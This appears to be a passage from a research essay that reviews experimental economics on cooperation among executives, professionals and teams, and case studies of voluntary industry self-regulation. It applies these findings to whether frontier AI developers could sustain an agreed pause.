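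A simplified example shows why. Ten players each lose €15 if the group misses the threshold, and the next unit costs its contributor €1. If the group is one unit short of a known threshold, a player who contributes that unit spends €1 to save €15. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of 100 units, one more unit reduces the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the contributor, so a selfish player keeps the euro. But it is worth €1.50 to the ten players together, so uncertainty turns the assurance game back into a social dilemma, in which all the players are worse off if everyone keeps the euro.

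In this example, contributing becomes worthwhile again if the range is narrower than 15 units. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested ranges of different widths in *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points*. Groups often avoided the catastrophe when the range was narrower than a dividing line of this kind and almost always failed when it was wider. Research that only slightly narrows a wide range may therefore not change behaviour.

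Making the catastrophe worse can have the same effect as narrowing the range. If each player stood to lose €150 instead of €15, one more unit would be worth €1.50 to its contributor, so even a selfish player would pay €1 for it.

### The money, the lead and the danger

The sums that AI companies handle resemble the first change, in which all payoffs grow together. Anthropic's stock market listing raised $81 billion, about four million times the average *Golden Balls* jackpot. No experiment has used stakes near that size, so the finding that larger stakes matter little is only weak evidence about such companies. Large sums could even make short pauses easier, because a delay costing several hundred million dollars may look small to a company that has just raised $81 billion.

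The prize for leading resembles the second change, and it is the more worrying one. In the Nottingham games, defecting against a cooperator paid at most 60 percent more than cooperating, and on *Golden Balls* it paid 100 percent more. For the developer in the opening table that expects a lasting lead, racing is worth 314 percent more than pausing.

Concern for rivals is unlikely to outweigh such a gain. Without the lead, a developer that races gains 2, while its three rivals lose 9 in total. It would hold back if it valued each unit its rivals lost at more than 0.22 units of its own. With the lead, it would hold back only if it valued each unit they lost at more than 2.4 units of its own. Executives have also watched the prize grow, so they are more like the participants who saw several games than those who saw only one. Concern for the public could still restrain them, since the public would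 bear much of the harm from a disaster.

The danger from advanced AI resembles the third change, in which the threshold is unknown. Nobody knows which capability, or how many developers racing at once, would cause a disaster. In the opening table, a disaster that lowers each developer's payoff by 6 is enough to make pausing the best reply, because everyone knows that a single racer will cause it. If the number of racers needed is equally likely to be one, two, three or four, each additional racer raises the chance of disaster by only 25 percentage points. A developer that races then gains 2 and loses 1.5 in expected damage. To deter a selfish developer, the disaster would have to lower each developer's payoff by more than 8, or by more than 88 if racing also won the lasting lead.

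Some developers may think that they would lose far more than that in a disaster. With a loss of 1,000, a developer should give up even the lasting lead if it believes that racing adds more than 2.2 percentage points to the risk, but should race if it puts the added risk at 1 point. Amodei and Zuckerberg could therefore care equally about avoiding a disaster and still disagree about slowing down.

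Developers or governments could create a known threshold by agreeing on a level of capability that nobody may exceed without adequate safeguards, as OpenAI proposed in November. They still would not know where the danger begins. In the experiments, missing the threshold triggered the loss automatically, but a developer that exceeded an agreed limit might suffer nothing. The agreement would therefore need a penalty that outweighs the prize for exceeding the limit first.

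## Executives, professionals and teams compared with students

Most participants in these experiments were students, who are easy to recruit and cheap to pay. Fréchette (2014), in *Experimental Economics Across Subject Populations*, adds that other researchers can easily repeat a student experiment if they doubt its result. For example, when Charness and colleagues added a simple payoff table to the instructions of a game about wages and effort, participants were much less generous, apparently because some of the earlier generosity had come from misunderstanding.

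Senior people are much harder to study than students. UC Merced reports that experiments with just over 100 high-ranking decision-makers took more than two years. *Elite Decisionmaking and International Law* points out that many elites cannot accept the payments researchers usually offer, and recruiting a representative group is often impossible. Large samples are sometimes possible, though. In *How Do Politicians Bargain?*, Sheffer and colleagues had 1,100 sitting politicians in five countries play a bargaining game.

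A fair comparison gives professionals and students the same game in a similar setting, for sums that matter about equally to both. Early studies often failed to match the incentives. In 1985, Burns compared nine wool buyers with nine students in an auction. The students bid in a course exercise that counted towards their grade, while Burns promised the buyers only that she would reveal who had traded best. Any difference in behaviour between the two groups could have come from the incentives.

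List has argued that, for many laboratory games, a representative environment matters more than a representative sample. If so, even a chief executive's choices in an anonymous game for $65 may be a poor guide to what the same person would do at work. In *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments*, List (2026) nevertheless defends the laboratory against economists who prefer to study people going about their daily lives.

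### Chief executives in trust games

Executives might be more selfish than students if selfish people are more likely to reach the top. *The Hidden Costs and Returns of Incentives* (Fehr and List, 2004) tested this with 76 chief executives of Costa Rican coffee mills and 126 undergraduates. The participants played in anonymous pairs. Each player started with 10 units of experimental money, and each unit was worth $2 to an executive and $0.20 to a student. One player could send any number of units to the other, and the researchers tripled them. The receiver then decided how much to return. A selfish receiver would return nothing, so a selfish sender who foresaw this would send nothing.

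In another version, the sender could also threaten to fine the receiver 4 units for returning less than the sender had asked for.

| | Students | Executives |
|---|---|---|
| Units sent, no threat possible | 4.0 | 5.9 |
| Share of the tripled money returned, no threat possible | 32% | 44% |
| Share returned when the sender could threaten but didn't | 53% | 61% |
| Share returned when the sender threatened | 35% | 33% |
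| Senders who threatened | 79% | 61% |

Executives trusted their partners more than students did, and returned more. When no threat was possible, a pair of executives earned 31.9 of a possible 40 units, and a pair of students earned 28.0. Both groups returned the most when the sender could have threatened a fine and chose not to. Most senders threatened one anyway. Executives who did so ended with 10.0 units on average, compared with 16.5 for those who didn't. The fine was too small to force a selfish receiver to return more than 4 units, and the threat seems to have offended receivers who would have returned more.

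The executives were mostly older, richer and more often male than the students, so their jobs may not explain the difference. They also came from a single industry and may have thought of their anonymous partners as colleagues.

Holm, Nee and Opper (2019), in *Strategic decisions*, dealt with the first of these problems by comparing 200 chief executives of medium-sized private firms with 200 similar people who were not chief executives. Everyone played three games for money, including a prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, in which each player does best by standing firm while the other gives way, but both do very badly if neither gives way. The executives cooperated more, were less aggressive and earned much more than the comparison group. However, the executives did not make the choices that would have earned them the most, given what they expected their opponents to do.

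These two studies are good evidence against the idea that running a company makes people selfish in every setting, or that only selfish people get to run one. However, an executive who cooperates with an anonymous partner when a modest sum is at stake may behave differently towards a known competitor.

### Nurses, fishermen and wool buyers

Other professionals usually behave much like students. Fréchette surveyed 13 papers that compared the two groups, and in nine of them both groups responded similarly to the incentives. Where they differed, professionals were more often the ones further from the theoretical prediction. In games where theory predicts selfishness, this can mean that they cooperated more.

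Fréchette describes two such cases. Carpenter and Seki found that Japanese shrimp fishermen contributed more than students in a public goods game. Fishermen whose boats shared all their income and expenses contributed about as much as those whose boats did not. Cadsby and Maynes compared nurses with students in a game where the group received the public good only if contributions reached a threshold. The students' contributions began near the threshold and fell well below it, while the nurses' began well above it and ended close to it, so the nurses did much better at securing the public good.

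Cooperation can decline even among people who start out more generous. Belot and colleagues compared students with other people recruited in Oxford. The non-students contributed more in a repeated public goods game, but contributions fell at a similar rate in both groups, and by the tenth round the difference was no longer statistically significant. Fewer of the non-students understood the instructions, so confusion may explain some of their extra giving.

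Professionals also bring habits from work that may not suit the game. In Burns's auction, prices fell sharply during each session, but seven of the nine wool buyers said they hadn't noticed. They were used to prices varying with the quality of the wool, but every unit in the experiment was identical. The students earned much more than the buyers. AI executives might likewise treat a public goods game as a race because they are used to racing.

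### Lobbyists and the rule against misleading people

Professional rules could make people more cooperative. Lobbyists' guidelines, for instance, forbid cheating and misinforming, partly because lobbyists need officials to believe them next time. Potters and van Winden (2000) tested whether such rules affect behaviour in the laboratory in *Professionals and students in a lobbying experiment*. They recruited 30 professionals, mostly public affairs and public relations officers, and 142 students, and paid the professionals four times as much as the students.

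In each round, a sender saw whether a disc was white or black and could pay to send the receiver a message about it. The receiver then chose between two options. Both players earned more from the second option if the disc was black, but only the sender did if it was white, which gave the sender a reason to mislead the receiver.

| | Students | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Sent a message when the disc was black | 70% | 87% |
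| Sent a message when the disc was white | 46% | 46% |
| Sent one every time it was black and never when it was white | 4% | 20% |

The professionals were better than the students at passing on information that helped both sides, but they were just as likely to send a message when the disc was white. Only three of the 15 professional senders (20 percent) separated the two cases perfectly. An earlier version of the study, *The Performance of Professionals and Students in an Experimental Study* (1996), found no significant or systematic differences between the groups. The experiment is at most weak evidence that the lobbyists still followed their rule when playing with strangers for money.

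### Bankers reminded of their jobs

People may also behave differently when they are thinking of themselves as professionals. Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014), in *Business Culture and Dishonesty in the Banking Industry*, asked employees of a large bank to toss coins in private and report the results, which determined how much they earned. Bankers who had first answered questions about their job reported more winning tosses than chance would predict, while those who had answered questions unrelated to work did not.

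Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019) repeated the experiment with bankers in other parts of the world and did not find the same effect. Cohn and colleagues replied that the banks willing to take part in the new study might not have been typical. It is therefore unclear whether the original result, which concerned honesty rather than cooperation, holds for bankers in general. The method would still be useful for studying AI developers, because the same employee could consider a pause from the perspective of a safety researcher or of someone trying to beat a rival.

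### Diplomats who refuse bad offers

Hafner-Burton, Hughes and Victor (2013) argued that highly experienced political elites are more likely than other people to make rational decisions. Members of the same research group later had senior American policy and business figures play the ultimatum game, in which rejecting an offer leaves both players with nothing, so a purely selfish player should accept any positive offer.

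According to UC San Diego's *Seasoned Policymakers Drive the Fairest Bargain of All*, these elites were more likely to reject low offers than typical samples of the public, and the most experienced were the most likely to do so. They also made fairer offers to one another, apparently because they expected low ones to be rejected. Rejecting bad offers may be a useful habit in a career of repeated negotiations, where a reputation for accepting little leads to worse offers. Age could be part of the explanation, since experienced policymakers tend to be older and Fréchette reports that older people reject more offers in such games.

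If developers' leaders behave this way, they might refuse a pause that protects them from disaster but leaves a rival permanently ahead. A company in third place might prefer no agreement to one it considers unfair.

Negotiators' skills may also matter. Walter (2014), in *Friday Puzzler*, describes research on whether patience and strategic skill affect which trade agreements people will support. One experiment involved 92 senior American policy figures. Among the 509 students studied, those better at anticipating other players' moves were more willing to ratify an agreement. This skill made about twice as much difference as adding a way to enforce the agreement.

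### When a team makes the decision

A company's leaders rarely decide alone, and groups can behave differently from individuals. *Beyond the Group Mind* (Wildschut et al., 2003) reviewed 130 comparisons from experiments in which the players' interests partly conflicted. Groups facing other groups were generally more competitive than individuals facing other individuals.

*Team versus Individual Play in Finitely Repeated Prisoner Dilemma Games* (Kagel and McGee, 2016) found that teams of two cooperated less than individuals at first but soon cooperated more. In their conversations, team members worked out that both sides would earn more by cooperating for most of the game, even though they expected defection near the end. *Teams in a Public Goods Experiment with Punishment* (Auerswald and colleagues, 2018) found that teams contributed more than individuals and spent less on punishment.

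The length of the game probably explains part of the disagreement. If discussion helps people see where their interests lie, teams should defect more than individuals in a single round, where defection earns more, and cooperate more in a long game, where cooperation can earn more. Kagel and McGee's results fit this explanation. It would also explain why the teams that made promises as often as individuals broke them more often, since they had no later rounds with the same partner.

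Another difficulty is that teams usually play against teams and individuals against individuals. A team may defect because its own members are greedier, or because they expect the other team to be. To separate these explanations, researchers need to also have teams play individuals, or use the strategy method so that players don't have to guess what the other side will do.

The way a team reaches its decision could also matter. Suppose each member of a three-person team independently favours cooperating or defecting, and nobody changes their mind during the discussion:

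| Share of people who favour cooperating | One person decides | Majority of three decides | All three must agree to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 65% | 22% |
| 40% | 40% | 35% | 6% |

A majority vote makes teams more cooperative than individuals if most people already favour cooperating, and less cooperative if most don't. Requiring unanimity to cooperate makes teams much less cooperative in both cases. Teamwork could therefore appear to increase cooperation in one game and reduce it in another, even if it changed nobody's preferences. However, Auerswald and colleagues found that teams contributed more than individuals under both majority and unanimity rules. Team members probably persuade one another, so adding up their initial opinions would not predict what the team does.

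### Deciding with other people's money

An executive also decides on behalf of shareholders, who may want something different. Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010), in *Self-Interest through Delegation*, studied people who could share money with a recipient or hire an agent to decide how much to share. Recipients got much less when agents decided, often close to nothing. The people who hired agents could take the money without making the selfish choice themselves, and the agents could tell themselves they were only doing their job.

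This was a sharing game, so it does not directly show how agents would behave in a social dilemma. But it shows a risk that was absent from the trust games with the coffee-mill executives, who were deciding about their own earnings and could not be replaced for being too generous.

### Executives who own part of the company

The executives in these experiments ran coffee mills and medium-sized firms. Nobody appears to have run a comparable experiment with the leaders of frontier AI companies, or with teams of executives deciding, on behalf of shareholders, whether to keep a promise to rivals. There are so few frontier developers that even an experiment with all their chief executives would have a tiny sample. Researchers could learn more by recruiting leadership teams from other technology companies to play a repeated game in which investors share the earnings and can replace the teams.

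Such an experiment could test whether owning only part of a company makes its leader more willing to cooperate. In the game where benefits add up, an executive who received the developer's whole gain of 2 from racing would hold back only if they weighted rivals' losses at 0.22 or more. An executive who owns 10 percent of the company would gain 0.2, so a weight of just over 0.02 would be enough.

The smaller personal gain makes restraint easier only if the executive is free to act on it. An executive who feels obliged to earn as much as possible for shareholders will still count the full gain of 2. One who doesn't may still race if the board would otherwise appoint someone who will. Rivals therefore need to know who could dismiss a chief executive for keeping a promise to pause.

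## Evidence from firms in voluntary industry programmes

Companies sometimes promise as a group to do more than the law requires, such as cutting pollution or giving up a kind of advertising. Unlike laboratory games, these programmes can show how firms behave over several years with their own money at stake. But firms choose whether to join, and outsiders rarely learn why a firm kept or broke its promise.

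### From the laboratory to the forest

Ideally, researchers would measure both how many conditional cooperators a real group contains and how well it cooperates. Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld (2010) did this for 49 groups in Ethiopia that each manage a forest in common, in *Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management*. They measured conditional cooperation with an experiment, asked members how much effort they put into monitoring the forest, and recorded each forest's condition. Groups with more conditional cooperators managed their forests better, partly because conditional cooperators did more monitoring.

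The causation could run the other way, since people whose neighbours look after the forest may learn to expect cooperation. Rustagi's later study, *The interdependence of rules and cooperative values in commons management*, tries to address this by accounting for how the groups formed and how they already differed. It found that groups did best when they had both cooperative values and formal rules about using the forest.

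Nobody appears to have done a comparable study of firms. It would require dozens of industries with similar agreements, a measure of how each firm's leaders respond to others' cooperation, and an outcome that can be compared across industries. Researchers who study firms therefore start from the outcomes and try to work out what the agreement contributed.

### Why members differ from non-members

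*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses three ways industry self-regulation can fail. Bad performers may join to hide among good ones (adverse selection), firms may join and then make no effort (moral hazard), and others may free ride by staying out. Jennifer Nash, who studied trade associations' environmental codes, points out that firms can share many of the benefits of an association's work without joining.

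Adverse selection makes it hard to measure how much effort a programme adds. Suppose a programme has no effect. If it attracts firms that would have cut their emissions by 25 percent anyway, while the rest of the industry cuts by 10 percent, it will seem to have reduced its members' emissions by an extra 15 percentage points. If it attracts firms that were going to do nothing, it will seem to have done harm.

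### Responsible Care

The US chemical industry started Responsible Care in October 1989, at the end of a decade in which the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. The disaster at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people, had damaged the reputation of companies that had nothing to do with it.

The industry's main trade association required its members to adopt codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to reduce waste but did not specify by how much, and each company assessed its own progress. When King and Lenox (2000) studied the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the association had never expelled a member for falling short. They note that antitrust rules often limit the penalties competitors can impose on one another.

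King and Lenox followed about 1,500 chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, of which 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Large plants had to report their toxic releases to the government whether or not they were members, so the data did not depend on the programme. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and branch of the industry, and measured how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

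Members were larger and better known than non-members, and their plants were dirtier than similar non-member plants. Dirty plants usually improve faster, perhaps because they still have cheap ways to cut pollution. Yet after King and Lenox adjusted for this tendency, members improved more slowly than non-members.

A stricter comparison measured how the same company's performance changed when it joined or left. The difference between members and non-members was then no longer statistically significant. This comparison relies on the few companies that joined or left after 1990, so it could have missed a real effect in either direction. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The study is therefore better evidence that the programme failed to speed up members' improvement than that it slowed their improvement down.

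The industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Non-members began to improve faster after 1990, while members kept improving at about the same rate as before. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it. If so, comparing members with non-members understates what the programme achieved, because it affected non-members too.

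The programme later became stricter. An industry representative told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that outsiders would verify a mandatory security programme.

### The dispute over 33/50

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched its 33/50 programme in 1991. The programme asked companies to help cut national releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33 percent by 1992 and 50 percent by 1995. About 1,300 companies joined. None had to accept an individual numerical target, and any could leave without penalty.

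According to the EPA, the country reached the 50 percent target a year early. But the baseline year was three years before the programme began, so cuts that companies had already made by then also counted.

Researchers have disagreed about the programme's effect ever since. *Voluntary Pollution Reductions* (Innes and Sam, 2008) reports that in the early research, Khanna and Damon (1999) found that the programme led to significant reductions, but Vidovic and Khanna (2007) found that this effect vanished after allowing for changes over time. Vidovic and Khanna's paper, *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, attributed the decline in pollution to a trend that was independent of the programme.

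*Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?* (Vidovic and Khanna, 2011) then compared 2,034 individual plants belonging to 197 companies that had joined the programme. The EPA counted a company as a participant even if only one of its plants took part, so a plant could free ride on others with the same owner. Plants that had made their own commitment cut their emissions no more than similar plants that had not.

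Comparing plants with and without a commitment, all owned by participating companies, removes many differences between companies. But if joining led a company to clean up all its plants, those without a commitment would have improved too, and the comparison would show no effect.

Bi and Khanna (2012) reached the opposite conclusion in *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*. They found that participating plants reduced their releases significantly faster than others, and that the effect looked weaker when they recorded participation by company. An earlier paper by the same researchers had also included plants whose owners never joined, which may partly explain the disagreement. *Inducing pollution prevention adoption* reports that participants were 38 percent more likely to adopt pollution prevention practices, after adjusting for plants' choice of whether to participate.

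The programme may have helped, but its effect was not large or consistent enough to show up in every reasonable comparison. Reviews of other programmes are no more encouraging. Darnall and Sides combined nine studies and found disappointing results for participants, according to Environmental Protection's *Study* (2008). Darnall partly blamed weak goals. A review in the magazine Resources (2007) found no truly convincing evidence of dramatic improvements and expressed hesitation about recommending voluntary programmes where the aim is a major change in behaviour.

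### Early and late joiners in Climate Challenge

In the mid-1990s, the Clinton administration was considering limits on greenhouse gases. American electric utilities hoped to show that limits were unnecessary, and agreed with the Department of Energy on a voluntary programme called Climate Challenge. Each utility set its own commitment for 2000 and could quit at any time without penalty.

*Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* (Delmas and Montes-Sancho, 2009) compared 62 utilities that joined at the opening ceremony in March 1995 with 21 that joined later and 49 that never joined. Participants as a whole did not cut their carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity significantly more than non-participants. Early joiners did, but late joiners did not.

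A utility may join because it already knows that its emissions are about to fall. To reduce this problem, the researchers first estimated how likely each utility was to join early, late or never, using factors such as its size, its visibility, its investment in pollution controls and the environmental voting record of its state's members of Congress. They then used these probabilities, instead of actual membership, to explain emissions.

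The method works only if at least one factor on that list affects emissions solely by making a utility more likely to join, which is doubtful. A utility under pressure from local politicians may cut its emissions whether or not it joins. The early joiners' better results could therefore be due to that pressure as much as to their promise.

The late joiners had invested less in pollution controls than either the early joiners or the utilities that stayed out. Delmas and Montes-Sancho call their participation symbolic, since they could improve their reputations without changing much. If researchers recorded only who signed, these utilities would look like conditional cooperators who joined after others had. Their emissions make them look more like free riders, though the estimate is imprecise because there were only 21 late joiners.

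Early joiners apparently tolerated this instead of cutting back, as conditional cooperators in the laboratory usually do. Delmas and Montes-Sancho suggest that the early joiners needed the late joiners' nominal membership to keep the programme going, and would have drawn attention to themselves by leaving.

### The distillers' advertising ban

In these programmes, each firm could do a little more or a little less. A ban is more like a pause than these programmes are, because a firm either keeps it or breaks it.

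American distillers observed a voluntary ban on radio advertising from 1936 and on television advertising from 1948. Beer and wine makers had no such ban. In June 1996, Seagram broke the ban by advertising its Crown Royal whisky on a television station in Corpus Christi, Texas. That November, the distillers' trade association lifted it.

Rivals could easily monitor compliance by watching television, but breaking the ban carried no fine. Seagram's main risk was that angry politicians would restrict alcohol advertising by law. Its gain was also limited at first, because the national networks went on refusing advertisements for spirits. NBC agreed to accept them in December 2001 but reversed the decision within a few months after heavy criticism. The networks' policies also make the ban's long life less impressive, because distillers had given up advertising that was often unavailable to them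 anyway.

The rapid end of the ban looks like conditional cooperators responding to a defection, but most distillers may already have wanted to end it, and Seagram may only have gone first. Spirits had been losing ground to beer and wine for years, and distillers complained that their competitors could advertise on television while they could not. Because the association released all its members together, nobody can tell which of them would have kept the ban on their own.

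### The Amazon soy moratorium

In 2006, after a Greenpeace campaign, the main traders of Brazilian soybeans agreed not to buy soy from newly cleared land in the Amazon. They worked with environmental groups to find soy planted on such land, using satellite images. A trader that bought it risked being exposed and losing European customers. Farmers had reason to dislike the agreement, because traders would refuse soy from newly cleared land even where Brazilian law allowed the clearing.

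In August 2025, Brazil's competition authority ordered the traders to suspend the moratorium while it investigated whether they had formed a cartel. A similar suspicion prompted the antitrust suit against AI developers. The authority later postponed its order until the start of 2026. The state of Mato Grosso, Brazil's largest soy producer, had also passed a law withdrawing tax benefits from companies that took part in agreements stricter than environmental law. The law took effect in January 2026, and that month Abiove, the big traders' association, announced that it was leaving the moratorium.

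Each trader stood to lose tax benefits by staying, whatever its rivals did, so it could have decided to leave without following a defector. But once some traders prepare to leave, the others have more reason to go, because they would have to compete for soy with companies that can buy from any farm. The timing suggests that government action started the departures, but it does not show how much each departure encouraged the next.

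### Nuclear operators and their regulator

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations has lasted much longer than most voluntary arrangements between competitors. American nuclear operators founded it in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its inspection teams include staff from other operators, so companies examine one another's plants.

King and Lenox contrast the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations with Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme. They cite Joseph Rees, who studied the institute in detail and considered it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The institute had fewer members than Responsible Care, and it could call on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees described as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the commission, and in one of these cases the commission ordered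 a shutdown.

Defection therefore carried heavy penalties. An operator with poor ratings could also face higher insurance premiums, because the industry's mutual insurer took the ratings into account. There is no sign that other operators copied those that fell short. They had little reason to, because government regulation limited competition between utilities, so operators did not lose customers to less careful ones.

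It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from peer review. All American nuclear operators joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with, and the government tightened its own rules after the same accident. The case fits King's later conclusion, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and need impartial checks on whether members comply.

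### Reciprocity or a changed market

When one firm breaks an agreement and others follow, there are several possible explanations. The others may want to reciprocate. They may be carrying out a threat in order to restore cooperation later. They may have learned from the first firm that the public hardly objects. Or the first firm's defection may have changed the market in a way that makes following it more profitable.

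Suppose a television campaign would bring a distiller 10 in extra profit but cost it 12 in airtime and public anger, so it keeps to the industry's voluntary ban on television advertising. After a rival breaks the ban, most of the anger falls on that rival, and the same campaign would cost the distiller only 7. It would now gain 3 by advertising, so it follows the rival without caring about fairness.

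In other markets, the gain from defecting shrinks after somebody else has defected. The four-seller market described earlier is an example:

| One seller's profit in the four-seller market | Three rivals make 10 units each | One rival makes 25, the other two make 10 each |
|---|---|---|
| Seller keeps making 10 units | 400 | 250 |
| Seller makes the most profitable quantity | 625 | 306 |
| Gain from abandoning restraint | 225 | 56 |

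If a seller resists a gain of 225 but gives in for 56 after another seller defects, greater temptation can't be the reason. The seller may want to punish the defector, or it may have held back only to protect future cooperation that it now considers lost. Interpreting a real case therefore starts with estimating whether the defection made it more or less profitable for the others to follow.

Records from before Seagram's defection would help most in explaining why other distillers bought airtime. A distiller that had booked airtime before Seagram's advertisement appeared was not responding to Seagram. Board papers could show whether executives discussed lost sales, unfair treatment or the weak public reaction, although companies have reason to describe their motives flatteringly.

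Researchers could also compare members that compete directly with the defector to those that do not. Suppose that 10 percent of members leave an agreement in a normal year, but in the year after a defection, 60 percent of direct competitors and 25 percent of members that sell in other regions leave. Lost sales cannot explain the 15-percentage-point increase among members in other regions. Reciprocity could, and so could learning that the defector went unpunished. To separate these two explanations, researchers would need cases in which the defector suffered a heavy penalty. Firms that would leave only because they expected no punishment should then stay.

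The reverse test is to find a change in the market that involves no defection. The Mato Grosso law comes close, since it made staying in the moratorium more expensive for every trader at once. If traders with little business in the state left only after their rivals did, that would be some evidence that they were responding to their rivals. It would not prove reciprocity, because they might have left because they were losing suppliers to those rivals.

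### The case closest to AI developers

The distillers' ban most resembles a pause among AI developers. A few companies competed directly, any of them could gain by breaking the promise, and no regulator enforced it. Beer and wine producers were never part of the ban and benefited from it, much as Chinese developers could benefit from an American pause. The distillers could not hold these competitors to the ban, and grew more resentful as they lost business to them.

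The nuclear institute resembles the AI case more closely than the distillers' ban does in one important respect, because one company's accident could harm the whole industry. Its inspectors also did work similar to that of embedded evaluators. But nuclear operators could spend money on safety without losing customers, while a developer that pauses may lose them to competitors that continue. The operators also knew that a regulator could shut down a plant, and no American regulator has a comparable duty to stop an unsafe training run.

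AI developers differ from the distillers in ways that mostly make a pause harder. Seagram's rivals could see its advertisement on the day it ran and answer with their own within weeks. A secret training run is much harder to detect, and rivals might be unable to catch up afterwards. The national networks also limited Seagram's gain by refusing to carry its advertisements, but chip suppliers might be reluctant to turn away a developer that broke a pause.

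However, distillers faced no shared disaster. The prospect of one can give even a selfish developer a reason to keep pausing after a rival has resumed, as long as its pause still reduces the danger.
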